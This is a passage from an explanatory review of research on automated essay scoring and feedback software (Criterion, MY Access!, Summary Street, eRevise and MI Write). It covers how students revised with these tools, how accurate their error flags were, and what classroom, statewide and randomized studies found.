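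Appeals also correct only scores that are too low, because no school has a reason to challenge one that is too high, even though a student who passes by mistake may miss out on extra help. In the random check, the engine's average scores were close to the human averages, so some of its scores must have been too high and others too low. Reviewing only the scores that seem too low makes results fairer for those students, but raises the results of districts that appeal relative to those that don't.

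In September 2026, about 27,200 students received extra credit on the reading exams for reasons unrelated to the scoring engine. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), a reprint of another article by Menchaca, reports that the questions asked students to type a number, a word or a short phrase, and that the engine had scored none of the answers. Each year, content experts look for answers that deserve credit but don't fit the original scoring rules. Kobersky gave the example of a student who typed "ferst" when the correct answer was "first". The experts reviewed more than 1.6 million exams and lowered no scores. Their review raised the scores of about twice as many students as the appeals did, and no district had to request or pay for it.

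## What students revised when they used Criterion and MY Access!

Students using Criterion or MY Access! can revise an essay after seeing its score and submit it again, whereas students in Texas get their exam scores too late to change their essays. Several research teams have studied how often students revised and what they changed.

### A session with each tool

In either program, the student starts with a topic, usually one the teacher has picked from the vendor's list. After the student submits an essay, Criterion displays an overall score and a menu of five feedback categories: organization and development, grammar, usage, mechanics, and style. According to ETS's *Results and Response*, the program highlights the relevant words in each category, and the student points at a highlight to read the comment.

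Criterion usually names an error without correcting it. *The Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Feedback and Students' Responses to It* (Lavolette, Polio and Kahng, 2015) gives the example of a student who wrote "If the group has problem". Criterion labeled this "missing article", and the student had to work out that the phrase should be "a problem".

MY Access! gives an overall score and separate scores for focus, organization, development, language use and mechanics. Its comments on spelling and grammar refer to particular words, but its advice on organization and development is generic. All eighth graders who score 3 for organization on a persuasive essay get the same advice, even if their essays have different problems.

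The student then edits the text and resubmits it, sometimes several times. The teacher can read the essay online, add comments and decide on a grade.

### How often students resubmitted

Grimes and Warschauer report that Attali (2004) analyzed 33,171 early Criterion submissions by American students in grades 6 to 12 and found that students had submitted 71 percent of the essays only once. Other records show more revision. Ramineni, Calico and Li, in *Integrating Product and Process Data in an Online Automated Writing Evaluation System*, examined a school year of Criterion use by eighth graders in 183 schools. Grimes and Warschauer collected MY Access! records from the two Californian districts they studied, which they call Farrington and Sunrise.

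| Students | Tool | Essays submitted only once |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 6 to 12, 2002–03 | Criterion | 71% |
| Grade 8, 183 schools | Criterion | 46% |
| Farrington, first year | MY Access! | 88% |
| Farrington, third year | MY Access! | 47% |
| Sunrise, third year | MY Access! | 39% |

Farrington used the same program throughout, so the change there probably came more from the teachers than from the software. Grimes and Warschauer suggest that teachers gradually learned to allow time for revision. Even in the third year, some teachers used MY Access! to practice for timed exams, and slow writers often ran out of class time. A single submission therefore doesn't mean the student ignored the feedback.

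Revised essays in the two districts averaged about three revisions, but some of the new versions were identical to the old ones. Students submitted only 3.7 essays a year on average. Teachers estimated that the program had increased the amount their students wrote by about a third, though Grimes and Warschauer consider this a rough guess.

Use can also decline within a single course. Klobucar, Deane and colleagues report in *Automated Essay Scoring and the Search for Valid Writing Assessment* that 603 first-year students at the New Jersey Institute of Technology had Criterion scores at the start of a semester, but only 273 had them at the end. The university had mainly wanted the early scores, to find students who needed tutoring.

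### Fewer errors or better essays

Students who revised in Criterion mostly corrected spelling and grammar. Attali found that error rates fell significantly between submissions, but that students rarely changed the organization of their essays. In the eighth-grade records, average scores rose with every attempt.

Higher scores are to be expected, since e-rater counts the same kinds of errors that Criterion highlights. In the invented e-rater example, correcting the essay's seven errors in grammar and mechanics would raise its score from 4.19 to about 4.7, which rounds to 5. Replacing a weak reason with a strong one of the same length and similar vocabulary would leave the score at about 4.2.

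The eighth-grade records also suggest that students improved their drafts more than their overall writing ability. The average score on the last attempt at their first assignment was almost always higher than on the first attempt at their fifth. But these usage records have no comparison group, and students who chose to revise may have been more motivated than the rest.

Shermis, Burstein and Bliss (2004) tested whether using Criterion helped students write better without it. They randomly assigned more than a thousand urban high school students, within the same classes, to use Criterion or do other writing assignments. Grimes and Warschauer report that the two groups' results on a state writing exam did not differ significantly. The Criterion group's essays became longer and had fewer errors, especially in mechanics. But this apparently compares the group's later essays with its earlier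 ones, so the students may have just become used to the task.

Kellogg, Whiteford and Quinlan (2010) compared 59 college students who received Criterion feedback continuously, intermittently or not at all. Hoang (2024) reports in *Effects of Automated Feedback on English as a Foreign Language Learners' Writing* that students with continuous feedback made fewer errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style, but their overall scores did not improve significantly. With about 20 students in each group, a difference between two groups would have to exceed roughly 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement.

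A much larger trial from ETS had a similar result. Rock (2007), in *The Impact of Short-Term Use of Criterion on Writing Skills*, studied 1,464 ninth graders in 61 classes. Most teachers contributed two classes, and Rock randomly chose one to use Criterion for four weeks while the other got the teacher's usual feedback. Both groups wrote and revised persuasive essays. All the students then wrote a new essay by hand, and teachers from outside the study scored it.

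| Score on the new essay | Criterion's advantage | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage and mechanics (1–4) | 0.11 points | 0.045 (one-tailed) |
| Overall quality (1–6) | 0.10 points | 0.34 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if Criterion had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.)

In Rock's study, four weeks of Criterion probably had at most a small effect on students' writing scores, compared with ordinary teacher feedback. The effect was 0.15 standard deviations on grammar, usage and mechanics, and about 0.10 on overall quality. Given the uncertainty in both figures, they are too close to show that Criterion taught students to avoid errors but not to write better essays. The effect on grammar, usage and mechanics was also only just significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in Criterion's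 favor. On the more common two-tailed test, the p-value would have been about 0.09.

### Teachers who doubted the scores

Of the 41 teachers in Farrington and Sunrise who answered the survey questions, 34 agreed that MY Access! saved them time, but only 14 agreed that its scores were fair and accurate. One teacher described a student who had accidentally left the word "So" at the end of an essay. When the student deleted it, the scores fell from 4s to 3s, and the student wanted to put it back.

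Doubts about the scores were reasonable. In a 2007 study by Wang and Brown, IntelliMetric, the scoring engine in MY Access!, gave failing scores to 2.8 percent of the students who wrote placement essays at a college in South Texas, while faculty members failed 27.1 percent.

Teachers could still use a score they doubted, because they mostly didn't grade with it. They said automated scores determined an average of 18 percent of a student's grade. The score was more useful for motivating students to keep writing. Students who finished early used to sit idle, but with MY Access! they would revise in the hope of a better score. Teachers and students compared it to a video game, and 30 of 40 teachers said students revised more with it than with a word processor. Grimes and Warschauer also saw teachers act more like coaches, since the software had already scored the essay.

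Warschauer and Grimes (2008) had earlier described similar contradictions in classes that used MY Access! or Criterion. Teachers and students recommended the software despite its flaws, yet students wrote little more than before. Teachers also said the software encouraged revision, but they scheduled little time for revising. The later records from Farrington suggest that this last problem was fixable, at least in a district with strong support. In Sunrise, where the vendor had an agreement to show the classes to potential customers, some teachers gave up on MY Access! during the fourth year as support declined and wireless network problems continued.

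The same program did much worse in Taiwan. Chen and Cheng (2008) studied three university classes in English as a foreign language, and one of the three teachers abandoned MY Access! after two assignments. None of the 53 students surveyed agreed that its scores were adequate, and only 12 found its written feedback helpful for revision. Students liked the program best in the class where the teacher required a score of at least 4 out of 6 before accepting an essay. Grimes and Warschauer partly attribute the difference between Taiwan and California to training, since the Taiwanese teachers had one hour of it and most of the Californian teachers had at least a day. The students' age may matter too, because university students probably expect more from comments than seventh graders do.

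### Fixing what the software highlights

Most corrections of highlighted errors improve the essay, so a student who makes all of them isn't gaming the software. These errors are easy to find and quick to fix, and fixing them can raise the score within seconds. The software doesn't highlight weak arguments, which take longer to fix, and fixing them may not raise the score. Students who respond sensibly to these incentives will fix surface errors and leave the argument alone.

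This explanation fits much of what happened in the Californian classrooms. Most revisions only corrected spelling, punctuation, grammar or word choice that MY Access! had highlighted. Students generally used this feedback before they tried the advice on organization and development. One teacher wrote that students wanted to know their scores but were reluctant to read the pages of suggestions. The teacher made checklists that forced them to read the suggestions.

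Another teacher sometimes hid the scores from honors students. Some who got a 6 on the first draft saw no reason to continue, but they kept revising when they couldn't see the score. This is only one teacher's observation, but it is the most direct evidence that the score itself affected when students stopped revising.

Students may also have neglected organization because the software gave them little information about it. In a sample of 3,317 essays, the five separate scores from MY Access! correlated with the overall score at 0.89 to 0.98, so a student who got a 3 for organization mostly learned that the whole essay was a 3. Everyone with that score received the same advice, so even a student who wanted to reorganize the essay would have had trouble knowing where to start.

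Students made superficial revisions long before this software existed. Grimes and Warschauer cite research from 1971 onward showing that students seldom revise schoolwork voluntarily, and that younger students are especially reluctant. Teachers can also encourage superficial revision. Wolf and Oh (2024), in *Investigating the Types and Use of Feedback*, found that teachers commented mainly on language use in middle school English learners' writing, rather than on content or organization.

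Students also left some easy errors unfixed. In Lavolette and colleagues' study, university students learning English as a second language ignored 41 percent of Criterion's correct flags for capitalization, but only 15 percent of its correct flags for badly formed verbs. If they were mainly choosing the easiest fixes, we would expect the opposite. Students using Write & Improve, another feedback program, made more substantial changes. About a quarter of their revisions changed the content (Liu and Yu, 2022).

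There is good evidence that highlights influence which errors students correct, but weaker evidence that they distract students from improving the argument. The records from California and from Criterion don't include similar students who revised without highlights, who might also have left the argument alone. In the survey, only 7 of 39 teachers thought that students wrote more mechanically and superficially with MY Access! than with a word processor.

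### Wrong flags and second-language writers

Error flags matter more to students writing in a second language, because they get more of them. Wolf and Oh found that Criterion gave English learners considerably more feedback than it gave their classmates. These students may also find it harder to tell when a flag is wrong. In the Californian schools, labels such as "adverb placement" often confused students, especially English learners.

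Lavolette and colleagues checked 1,540 of Criterion's flags on essays by 32 students at an American university. The table shows some of the common types.

| Criterion's label | Correct | Real error, wrong label | No such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Missing article | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| Preposition error | 74% | 1% | 25% |
| Fragment | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Extra article | 58% | 4% | 38% |
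| Spelling | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Wrong article | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| All flags | 75% | 14% | 11% |

Criterion did best on errors that could be identified with little context. Most singular countable nouns need an article, so a missing one is fairly easy to spot. Choosing between "a" and "the" is harder because it often depends on what the writer has already mentioned. Some wrong labels could mislead students, as when Criterion treated "advices" as a misspelling. A student who looked for the correct spelling would not learn that "advice" has no plural.

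Criterion also missed many errors. In ten randomly chosen essays, 206 sentences or sentence-like units contained at least one error, and Criterion flagged nothing in 95 (46 percent) of them. Tetreault and Chodorow (2008) had earlier reported that about 80 percent of Criterion's preposition flags were right, but that it found only 12 to 14 percent of all preposition errors. A detector can avoid false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but then a student may assume that an unmarked sentence is correct.

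During a 70-minute training session, the researchers warned students that Criterion made mistakes and showed them examples. Students still made a related change in response to 56 percent of the flags on text that was already correct, compared with 73 percent of the accurate flags. About one in twelve of the changes they made in response to flags was to text that had not needed changing. The researchers did not judge whether those changes introduced new errors, so some may have been harmless.

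Students also often ignored correct advice or failed to use it. Li, Lee and colleagues (2011) tracked errors with articles in essays by second-language writers. Students corrected 37 percent by following Criterion's suggestions, ignored 31 percent, and tried but failed to correct 12 percent. The other 20 percent disappeared because students changed the content. Chapelle and colleagues (2015) found that nearly half of Criterion's feedback led to no revision.

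Better accuracy in a revised draft seldom carried over to the next essay. Li, Feng and Saricaoglu (2017) found that students corrected nine types of errors between the first and revised drafts of the same essay. In the first drafts of later papers, they had improved on only one type, run-on sentences.

Lavolette and colleagues also found no significant improvement in the accuracy of first drafts over a semester, whether students got the feedback immediately or one to three weeks later. They report that the share of error-free sentences fell slightly, from 76 to 74 percent in one group and from 78 to 73 percent in the other. These may be the shares of sentences with errors, since 77 percent of the sentences in the ten-essay sample contained one. The students did get better at using the tool, responding to more of its correct flags by the last essay. But they all used Criterion, so the study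 can't show how they would have developed without it.

Hoang's study did have a comparison group: 37 students majoring in English at a Vietnamese university. Another 38 students wrote four essays in Criterion and had to revise them using its feedback on grammar, usage and mechanics. The comparison class wrote on the same topics but received no grammar feedback and did not have to revise. The teacher commented on content and organization in both classes. Despite the extra feedback and revision, the Criterion class showed no advantage in accuracy on a new handwritten essay at the end of the course, or on a second one four weeks later.

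Hoang also compared first and revised drafts and found that students had made no change in response to about a third of the flags. In response to most of the others, they added, deleted or replaced a word or short phrase. Hoang, like Lavolette and colleagues, had switched off Criterion's feedback on style and organization, so this doesn't show that students preferred small corrections to larger improvements. The study compared existing classes that differed in accuracy at the start. Hoang adjusted for this by comparing gains, but the comparison is still weaker than a randomized trial.

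Other software has had better results. Barrot (2021) found that Filipino students who had used Grammarly, a commercial writing assistant, for a semester wrote more accurately on a final test than a control group. Students said they had learned grammar from Grammarly's explanations. Ebadi and colleagues (2023) found that the use of articles improved most among students who received both Grammarly's feedback and a teacher's comments on grammar. Lasting gains in accuracy therefore seem possible, though the studies of Criterion give little reason to expect them from error flags alone.

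## Feedback on content: Summary Street and eRevise

Students using Criterion and MY Access! mostly fixed the errors the software highlighted. If students tend to follow whatever a program points out, feedback on ideas should lead them to revise their ideas. Two American research projects built systems that give such feedback. Summary Street, which began at the University of Colorado and New Mexico State University in the late 1990s, gives feedback on what a summary leaves out. eRevise, from the University of Pittsburgh and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, gives feedback on how students in about fifth to seventh grade use evidence from an article.

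### Comparing a summary with its source

A good summary is in the student's own words, so a program can't judge it just by looking for words from the source. If the source has "doctor" and the student writes "physician", a simple word comparison won't match them. Summary Street instead uses latent semantic analysis (LSA), the method behind the Intelligent Essay Assessor. LSA uses a large collection of text to work out which words occur in similar passages, and gives those words similar numerical representations.

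Suppose the whole collection is three very short passages. The first contains "doctor" and "hospital", the second "physician" and "hospital", and the third "farmer" and "crops". The program counts how often each word occurs in each passage, then looks for a smaller set of numbers that reproduces the counts as closely as possible. (The technique is called singular value decomposition.) Three numbers per word would reproduce these counts exactly, but the least important of the three only separates "doctor" from "physician". If the program keeps just two, that difference disappears:

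| Word | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Position: health | Position: farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| physician | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| hospital | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| farmer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| crops | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Doctor" and "physician" now have the same position because both occur with "hospital", even though they never occur together. Real systems typically use a few hundred numbers per word, and these rarely have a meaning as clear as "health" or "farming".

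The position of a text is roughly the sum of the positions of its words. Suppose the source has a health section with "doctor" and "hospital", at (2.12, 0), and a farming section with "farmer" and "crops", at (0, 2). A summary with "physician" and "hospital" is also at (2.12, 0), so its cosine, the measure of similarity that e-rater uses for vocabulary, is 1 with the health section and 0 with the farming section. The student has covered health without using the word "doctor", but has left out farming. Adding "crops" moves the summary to (2.12, 1), which raises its cosine with the farming section to 0.43 and lowers its cosine with the health section to 0.90.

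Summary Street turned these comparisons into a chart with a bar for each section of the source. If a bar fell short of a line, the student had to say more about that section. As Kintsch, Caccamise and colleagues explain in *Summary Street®*, the feedback showed whether the summary conveyed enough about each main topic and left the student to find the missing content in the source.

Without a length limit, a student could cover every section by writing down nearly everything, so the program also gave feedback on length (Kintsch, Steinhart and colleagues, 2000, *Developing Summarization Skills through the Use of LSA-Based Feedback*). The summaries were 100 to 250 words long, according to Matuschak's note *Wade-Stein & Kintsch*. The program also warned students about sentences that were too close to the source, because a copied sentence has the same position as the original and so looks like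 excellent coverage.

Like e-rater's topic features, LSA ignores word order, so Summary Street could detect that a student had skipped a section but not that the student had misunderstood it.

### Better summaries with the tool

In Wade-Stein and Kintsch (2004), sixth graders wrote better summaries with Summary Street's content feedback than without it. Their summaries covered the source more evenly, and the improvement was greater for texts that were hard to summarize. The students also spent more than twice as long on the task. The extra time may well be how the feedback worked, since a short bar gives a student a reason to keep going, but it makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the feedback's content and how much from the extra effort.

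In a study by Franzke and colleagues (2005), eighth graders practiced writing summaries for four weeks, with or without Summary Street. The students who used the tool wrote better summaries. On a separate reading test, they also did better on the questions that required the gist of a passage.

The reading test result is more interesting because students took the test without the chart. But the test measured comprehension, not writing. Students wrote the better summaries with the chart on the screen, so that improvement is only a revision outcome.

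Summary Street also needed the source text in advance. When Pearson sold the program to schools, the company tied it to the lessons in a series of science textbooks, as THE Journal reported in *Site Combines Reading Comprehension with Science Education* (2007).

### How eRevise looked for evidence

Summarizing is a narrow task, since everything a student should write is already in the source. Students using eRevise had to make an argument. Their teacher read aloud an article about a project to end poverty in a Kenyan village. They then wrote an essay, with three or four examples from the text, on whether the author had convinced them that the fight against poverty could be won in their lifetime. In a second class period, they revised their first draft with two pieces of advice shown beside it, and they never saw a score.

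*eRevise* (Zhang, Magooda and colleagues, 2019) explains how the program chose its advice. Experts listed the article's four main topics (the hospital, malaria, farming and school) and the words that go with each. The program then checked the essay six words at a time and counted a topic as mentioned if any six words included at least two that were similar to words on that topic's list. Like LSA, it judged similarity by how words are used, so "power" could match "electricity".

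A second list contained specific examples from the article. Because overlapping groups of six words often matched the same phrase, the program had to correct for double counting. In one student's draft, it found 11 matches but only 6 distinct examples, so it treated 5 of the 11 as duplicates. Six of the matches concerned the four main topics, and the program reduced this number in the same proportion:

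$$6 \times \left(1 - \frac{5}{11}\right) = 3.3$$

This rounds to 3 details. The program had also found only one topic, the hospital. It looked up the two numbers in a table that experts had designed:

| Topics found | Fewer than 3 details | 3 to 5 details | More than 5 details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | More evidence; more detail | More evidence; more detail | More evidence; more detail |
| 2 | More evidence; more detail | More detail; explain | More evidence; more detail |
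| 3 or 4 | More evidence; more detail | More detail; explain | Explain; connect to main idea |

The student therefore got advice to use more evidence and give more detail about each piece. Everyone in that position got the same wording, but it was fairly concrete. For instance, it included "The school fee was a problem" as an example of a sentence that was not specific enough, along with a better version.

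The researchers had a neural engine that agreed more closely with human raters than the one they used (quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70 versus 0.65). They chose the weaker engine because they could see which counts produced its score and attach advice to those counts. This seems the right choice for feedback, since a slightly more accurate score would not have helped students work out what to do next.

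The counts were still crude. When the student in the example revised, the program found three topics, but one of them, malaria, was a false match. The program also didn't check for copying, although its advice encouraged students to add examples from the article and some might paste them in. Each new article needed new lists and another check of the table. The researchers had tried to extract the lists automatically, but this made the scoring worse. The first version worked with only one article, and they later added another, about space exploration. A large language model can comment on the content of almost any assignment without such lists.

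### Most students tried, and few succeeded

In the first trial, 143 fifth and sixth graders in Louisiana revised an essay with eRevise. A trained grader scored the use of evidence in each draft from 1 to 4, without knowing which drafts were revised.

| Advice | Students | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence; more detail | 45 | 2.33 | 2.64 |
| More detail; explain | 27 | 2.22 | 2.26 |
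| Explain; connect to main idea | 71 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| All students | 143 | 2.62 | 2.72 |

The overall gain was about a tenth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant. Nearly all of it came from the students who were told to add evidence and detail. The tendency of low scorers to do better the second time can't fully explain their gain, because the middle group started lower and barely improved, though that group had only 27 students and its result could be due to chance. Of the 28 students with the top score on the first draft, 12 scored lower on the second. Their revisions may have made the essays worse, or the grader may have been inconsistent.

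The program's own counts improved more clearly. The average number of distinct examples rose from 9.7 to 11.2, and 101 students added at least one. Students put more of the article into their essays, but the count doesn't measure how well they used the examples.

Afrin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Annotation and Classification of Evidence and Reasoning Revisions in Argumentative Writing*, examined the same 143 pairs of drafts sentence by sentence. Of 1,475 changes, 775 concerned evidence or reasoning, a much larger share than one would expect from the studies of Criterion. The advice may not be the only reason, because the students also had a class period set aside for revising and no highlighted errors to distract them. But the advice did get students to work on the substance of their essays, and only 10 of them changed neither evidence nor reasoning.

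The sentences they added were often the wrong ones:

| Added evidence | Sentences | Added reasoning | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the claim | 159 | Connected the evidence to the claim | 90 |
| Repeated from the first draft | 70 | Failed to connect them | 62 |
| Irrelevant | 26 | Paraphrased the evidence | 50 |
| Not from the article | 10 | Unrelated commentary | 48 |
| | | Generic | 20 |

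Sixty percent of the added evidence was relevant, but only a third of the added reasoning connected the evidence to the claim. One student quoted the article on crops that died because people couldn't afford fertilizer, then explained that "the crops were dying" because the farmers couldn't afford any. Another wrote, "This evidence helps the statement that there was a lot of poverty", and put almost the same sentence after the next piece of evidence. These students evidently understood that an explanation should follow the evidence and refer back to the argument, but they didn't know how to write one.

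Wang, Matsumura and colleagues (2020), in *eRevis(ing)*, judged each pair of drafts as a whole and found that 20 percent of the students did not try to follow the advice. These students generally made small changes to wording or mechanics instead. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Young Students’ Writing Revisions* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 18 percent followed the advice successfully, which leaves about 62 percent who tried but did not succeed.

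A larger collection from the 2018–19 school year had a similar pattern. Li and colleagues' raters scored 600 pairs of drafts about the space article, from the classes of 34 teachers:

| Result of revision | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not try to follow the advice | 118 | 20% |
| Tried, no improvement | 215 | 36% |
| Slight improvement | 200 | 33% |
| Substantive improvement | 67 | 11% |

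Even the "slight" rating may overstate improvement, because the scoring guide gave it to students who were asked for more evidence and repeated the evidence they already had. This time, adding evidence was hardly easier than explaining it. The share of substantive improvements was 13 percent among students given the most basic advice and 11 percent in each of the other two groups.

A single revision may also be too little practice for a skill that most 11-year-olds haven't learned. In *The effect of automated feedback on revision behavior and learning gains*, Zhu, Liu and Lee (2019) studied a different system, for arguments in science, and found that students with higher initial scores were more likely to revise after the feedback. If that holds for other kinds of writing, content feedback could give the most help to students who already write fairly well. They also found that students learned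 more from task-specific feedback than from generic feedback, which supports the effort that went into eRevise's lists.

### What the validity studies concluded

The eRevise researchers recognized that agreement with human raters did little to show that their program measured students' use of evidence. Wang, Matsumura and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems*, summarize their other tests. In 65 sixth-grade classes in Maryland, eRevise's scores correlated moderately with results on the state reading test and less with math results. Scores were higher in classes that did more writing about texts, but had little relation to general reading instruction.

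These results are consistent with the score measuring evidence use, but they might also partly reflect essay length, one of the score's four features. Boys wrote significantly shorter essays, and removing length made the score fairer by gender but less accurate. The system did not use length to choose its advice.

Correnti and colleagues (2022) examined whether eRevise's advice worked as intended, using 266 pairs of drafts from the classes of 16 teachers. Students who were asked for more evidence included more pieces of it when they revised. When the researchers asked students what they had learned, the answers tended to resemble the advice they had received. The researchers took this as support for using eRevise to guide revision.

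That conclusion is reasonable but limited. The advice clearly influenced what students worked on and what they remembered, but whether it improved their essays is much less clear. The program used the same count to choose the advice and to measure improvement, and students with an unusually low count would tend to have a higher one next time even without advice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 summary that there were no comparison classes that revised without eRevise. The studies also measured only revision outcomes.

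### Help with carrying out the advice

Correnti and colleagues found larger improvements in classes where teachers gave substantive help, for example by elaborating on the program's advice. More than a third of the teachers didn't interact with students during the task and treated it as practice for the state test. Others answered questions such as "Is this enough evidence?" by sending students back to the program. Students who asked for substantive help and got it improved the most.

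Teachers were not randomly assigned to these groups, and students who ask good questions may be better at revising anyway. Still, the finding makes sense given how the revisions failed. A student who has just paraphrased the evidence needs someone to point this out, and eRevise gave advice only before the revision. Teachers wanted an active role, as eSchool News reported in *What do teachers want to see in automated writing evaluation systems* (2020), although they also valued the time the program saved.

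The researchers then tried to automate some of this help. *eRevise+RF* (2025) describes a successor that compares a student's first two drafts and gives feedback on the changes before the student writes a third. Students whose changes didn't work get help to try the same thing again, while the others move on to a new skill, such as explaining the evidence.

A system like this has to recognize a successful revision, which is harder for explanations than for added evidence. Li and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, score the 600 revisions from 2018–19. In its best version, its agreement with the human raters (quadratic weighted kappa) was 0.77 for students asked mainly to add evidence, but only 0.54 for those asked to explain it. Pairs of human raters reached about 0.75 across all the groups. GPT-4 also tended to give lower scores to the revisions that people considered substantive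 improvements, perhaps because its standard was too high for fifth graders.

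## MI Write in schools and what teachers did with it

Teachers' help seemed to make a difference with eRevise, but its researchers had no classes that revised without that help. Researchers have tested MI Write in a randomized trial, followed its use across entire districts and states, and recorded what teachers did with it. MI Write descends directly from Project Essay Grade (PEG), which Ellis Page began in 1964.

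### From PEG to MI Write

Measurement Incorporated, a testing company in North Carolina, sells MI Write for grades 3 to 12. The program used to be called PEG Writing, and a much larger version of Page's engine still computes the scores. Page's original engine combined 30 proxies in a regression. The current one measures hundreds of features and uses a neural network to predict human scores, according to *Writing motivation and ability profiles and transition during a technology-based writing intervention* (Cruz Cordero, Wilson and colleagues, 2023). North Carolina and Utah have had their own versions, called NC Write and Utah Compose.

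MI Write scores each submitted essay from 1 to 5 on six traits: ideas, organization, style, sentence fluency, word choice and conventions. The total runs from 6 to 30. Each trait comes with a question, such as "Does your writing have a clear conclusion?", and a suggestion, such as adding more details to a story. The program also marks spelling and grammar errors and recommends interactive lessons. Students can plan an essay in a graphic organizer, revise it several times and review one another's drafts. Teachers can add their own comments and view reports on each student's progress.

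Teachers can also set their own topics. *Implementing Automated Writing Evaluation in Different Instructional Contexts* (Palermo and Wilson, 2020) explains that the engine has a scoring model for each kind of writing (informative, argumentative and narrative), not for each topic. This makes MI Write much easier to fit into ordinary lessons than eRevise, which needed expert lists for every article. The drawback is that the advice is generic, so it can't show a student which part of a particular story needs more detail.

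As with MY Access!, the six scores also add little information beyond the overall score. In the randomized trial, they correlated with one another at 0.94 to 0.99.

### Students who used it more

Red Clay, the largest school district in Delaware, gave all its classes in grades 3 to 5 access to MI Write. Teachers believed that students were more motivated, wrote better and worked more independently than in earlier years, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *A Researcher-Practitioner Partnership Examining the Use of Automated Essay Evaluation Software* (2017). The teachers assigned topics and read the essays, but mostly skipped the peer reviews, lessons and reports.

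The results gave these impressions little support. Wilson, Huang and colleagues (2021) found only mixed and limited links between use of the program and students' results in data on 1,935 students and 135 teachers in the district. *Investigating the promise of automated writing evaluation for supporting formative writing assessment* (Wilson, Myers and Potter, 2022) followed 570 students and their 14 teachers, who liked MI Write but made limited use of it. Third graders improved between fall and spring in all three kinds of writing and fourth graders improved in narratives, but the other students tended not to improve. Neither study had a comparison group, so the students might have done worse without the program.

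Studies of whole states had more favorable results. Potter and Wilson (2021) examined 114,582 students in grades 4 to 11 and found that those who used the software more did better on the state writing test, even after adjusting for earlier results and demographics. Students in that state also made little use of peer review and the lessons.

Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Large-Scale Automated Writing Evaluation Implementation on State Test Performance*, applied a more careful method to data on 337,473 Utah students from the first year of Utah Compose. They used each student's background to estimate how likely that student was to be a frequent user, then weighted the other students so that, as a group, they resembled the frequent users.

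Suppose there are 100 frequent users, of whom 80 had high scores the year before, and 100 infrequent users, of whom 40 did. Comparing the groups directly would credit the software with the frequent users' head start. A student with high earlier scores has a probability of 80/120, or two thirds, of being a frequent user. For a student with low earlier scores, it is 20/80, or one quarter. Each infrequent user gets a weight of

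$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is that probability. The 40 infrequent users with high earlier scores therefore count double, as 80, and the 60 with low scores count one third each, as 20. Both groups now have the same mix.

Frequent users still did better on the state English test after this adjustment. *Exploring the effects of the statewide implementation of an automated writing evaluation*, a 2023 dissertation on Utah Compose, estimates the effect of greater use at 0.17 standard deviations compared with no use and 0.11 compared with less frequent use. In another study, of more than 130,000 Utah students, the benefit of continued use shrank, with gains of 9.14, 4.38 and 1.37 points in successive years on a 900-point scale, according to ASCD's *How Effective Is AI in Giving Writing Feedback?* (2025). The researchers suspected that students used the program less as they moved into high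 school.

Huang and Wilson regard their result as strong evidence that the software caused the improvement, but weighting balances only the characteristics researchers have measured. Teachers largely decide how often a class uses such a program, and a teacher who assigns eight essays in it probably also spends more time teaching writing. If the data don't include that extra teaching, its effect appears as part of the software's effect.

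### The randomized trial of 2021–22

A randomized trial avoids this problem because chance decides which teachers get the program. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded one with a $1,490,639 grant, listed in Joshua Wilson's (2025) curriculum vitae. The company's own staff designed and conducted the study with Wilson, of the University of Delaware, so the researchers were not independent of the company. The research firm Mathematica gave technical assistance, according to its *Study Methods for Briefs about MI Write Research Findings* (2023), which also describes the staff's role.

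The trial took place in 14 schools in three districts, where at least half the students were Black, Hispanic or from low-income families. The researchers randomly assigned 19 seventh- and eighth-grade English teachers to use MI Write and 18 to teach as usual. In October 2021, their 2,487 students read sources and wrote an argumentative essay about robots in the workplace. In May 2022, they did the same for voice-activated assistants. They wrote both essays in separate survey software, so the May essay tested whether any improvement carried over to writing outside MI Write.

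Teachers in the MI Write group had a two-hour training session, three further sessions during the year and at least five monthly coaching sessions. The researchers expected each student to complete eight graphic organizers, eight essays with at least two revisions each, eight interactive lessons and three peer reviews over eight months. Teachers were supposed to assign all of this and comment at least once on each of the five assignments from January to May.

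Wilson, Delgado and colleagues (2024) report in *Middle school teachers’ implementation and perceptions of automated writing evaluation* that the 19 teachers varied widely in their use of MI Write and did less than the trial required. The study combined the program's usage logs with surveys, interviews and focus groups. Pandemic absences and some remote teaching made it a hard year for any new program.

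Mathematica's *Teaching and Learning Writing with MI Write* (2023) describes the effects on writing quality as "inconsistent". Teachers became more confident about teaching writing and used more research-supported teaching methods. Students became more confident as writers, though Mathematica's summary for families, *Using an Automated Writing Feedback Tool* (2023), says only that MI Write "potentially likely" improved their confidence. These summaries don't give the size of the effects. For the full estimates, Measurement Incorporated's *MI Write* lists a 2025 article by Wilson, Palermo and colleagues in the *American Educational Research Journal*.

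Cruz Cordero and colleagues used the trial to study whether MI Write helped students move out of a pattern of low confidence and weak writing. They sorted students into four profiles by their confidence, how much they liked writing and their essay scores. The table shows two of those measures and which profiles the students in each fall profile were in by spring, with both groups combined.

| Fall profile | Confidence about ideas (0–100) | Essay score (6–30) | Same profile in spring | Higher profile | Lower profile |
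|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 13.9 | 54.9% | 45.1% | – |
| Low/mid | 56 | 16.1 | 56.8% | 34.7% | 8.5% |
| Mid/high | 77 | 17.8 | 59.7% | 22.3% | 18.1% |
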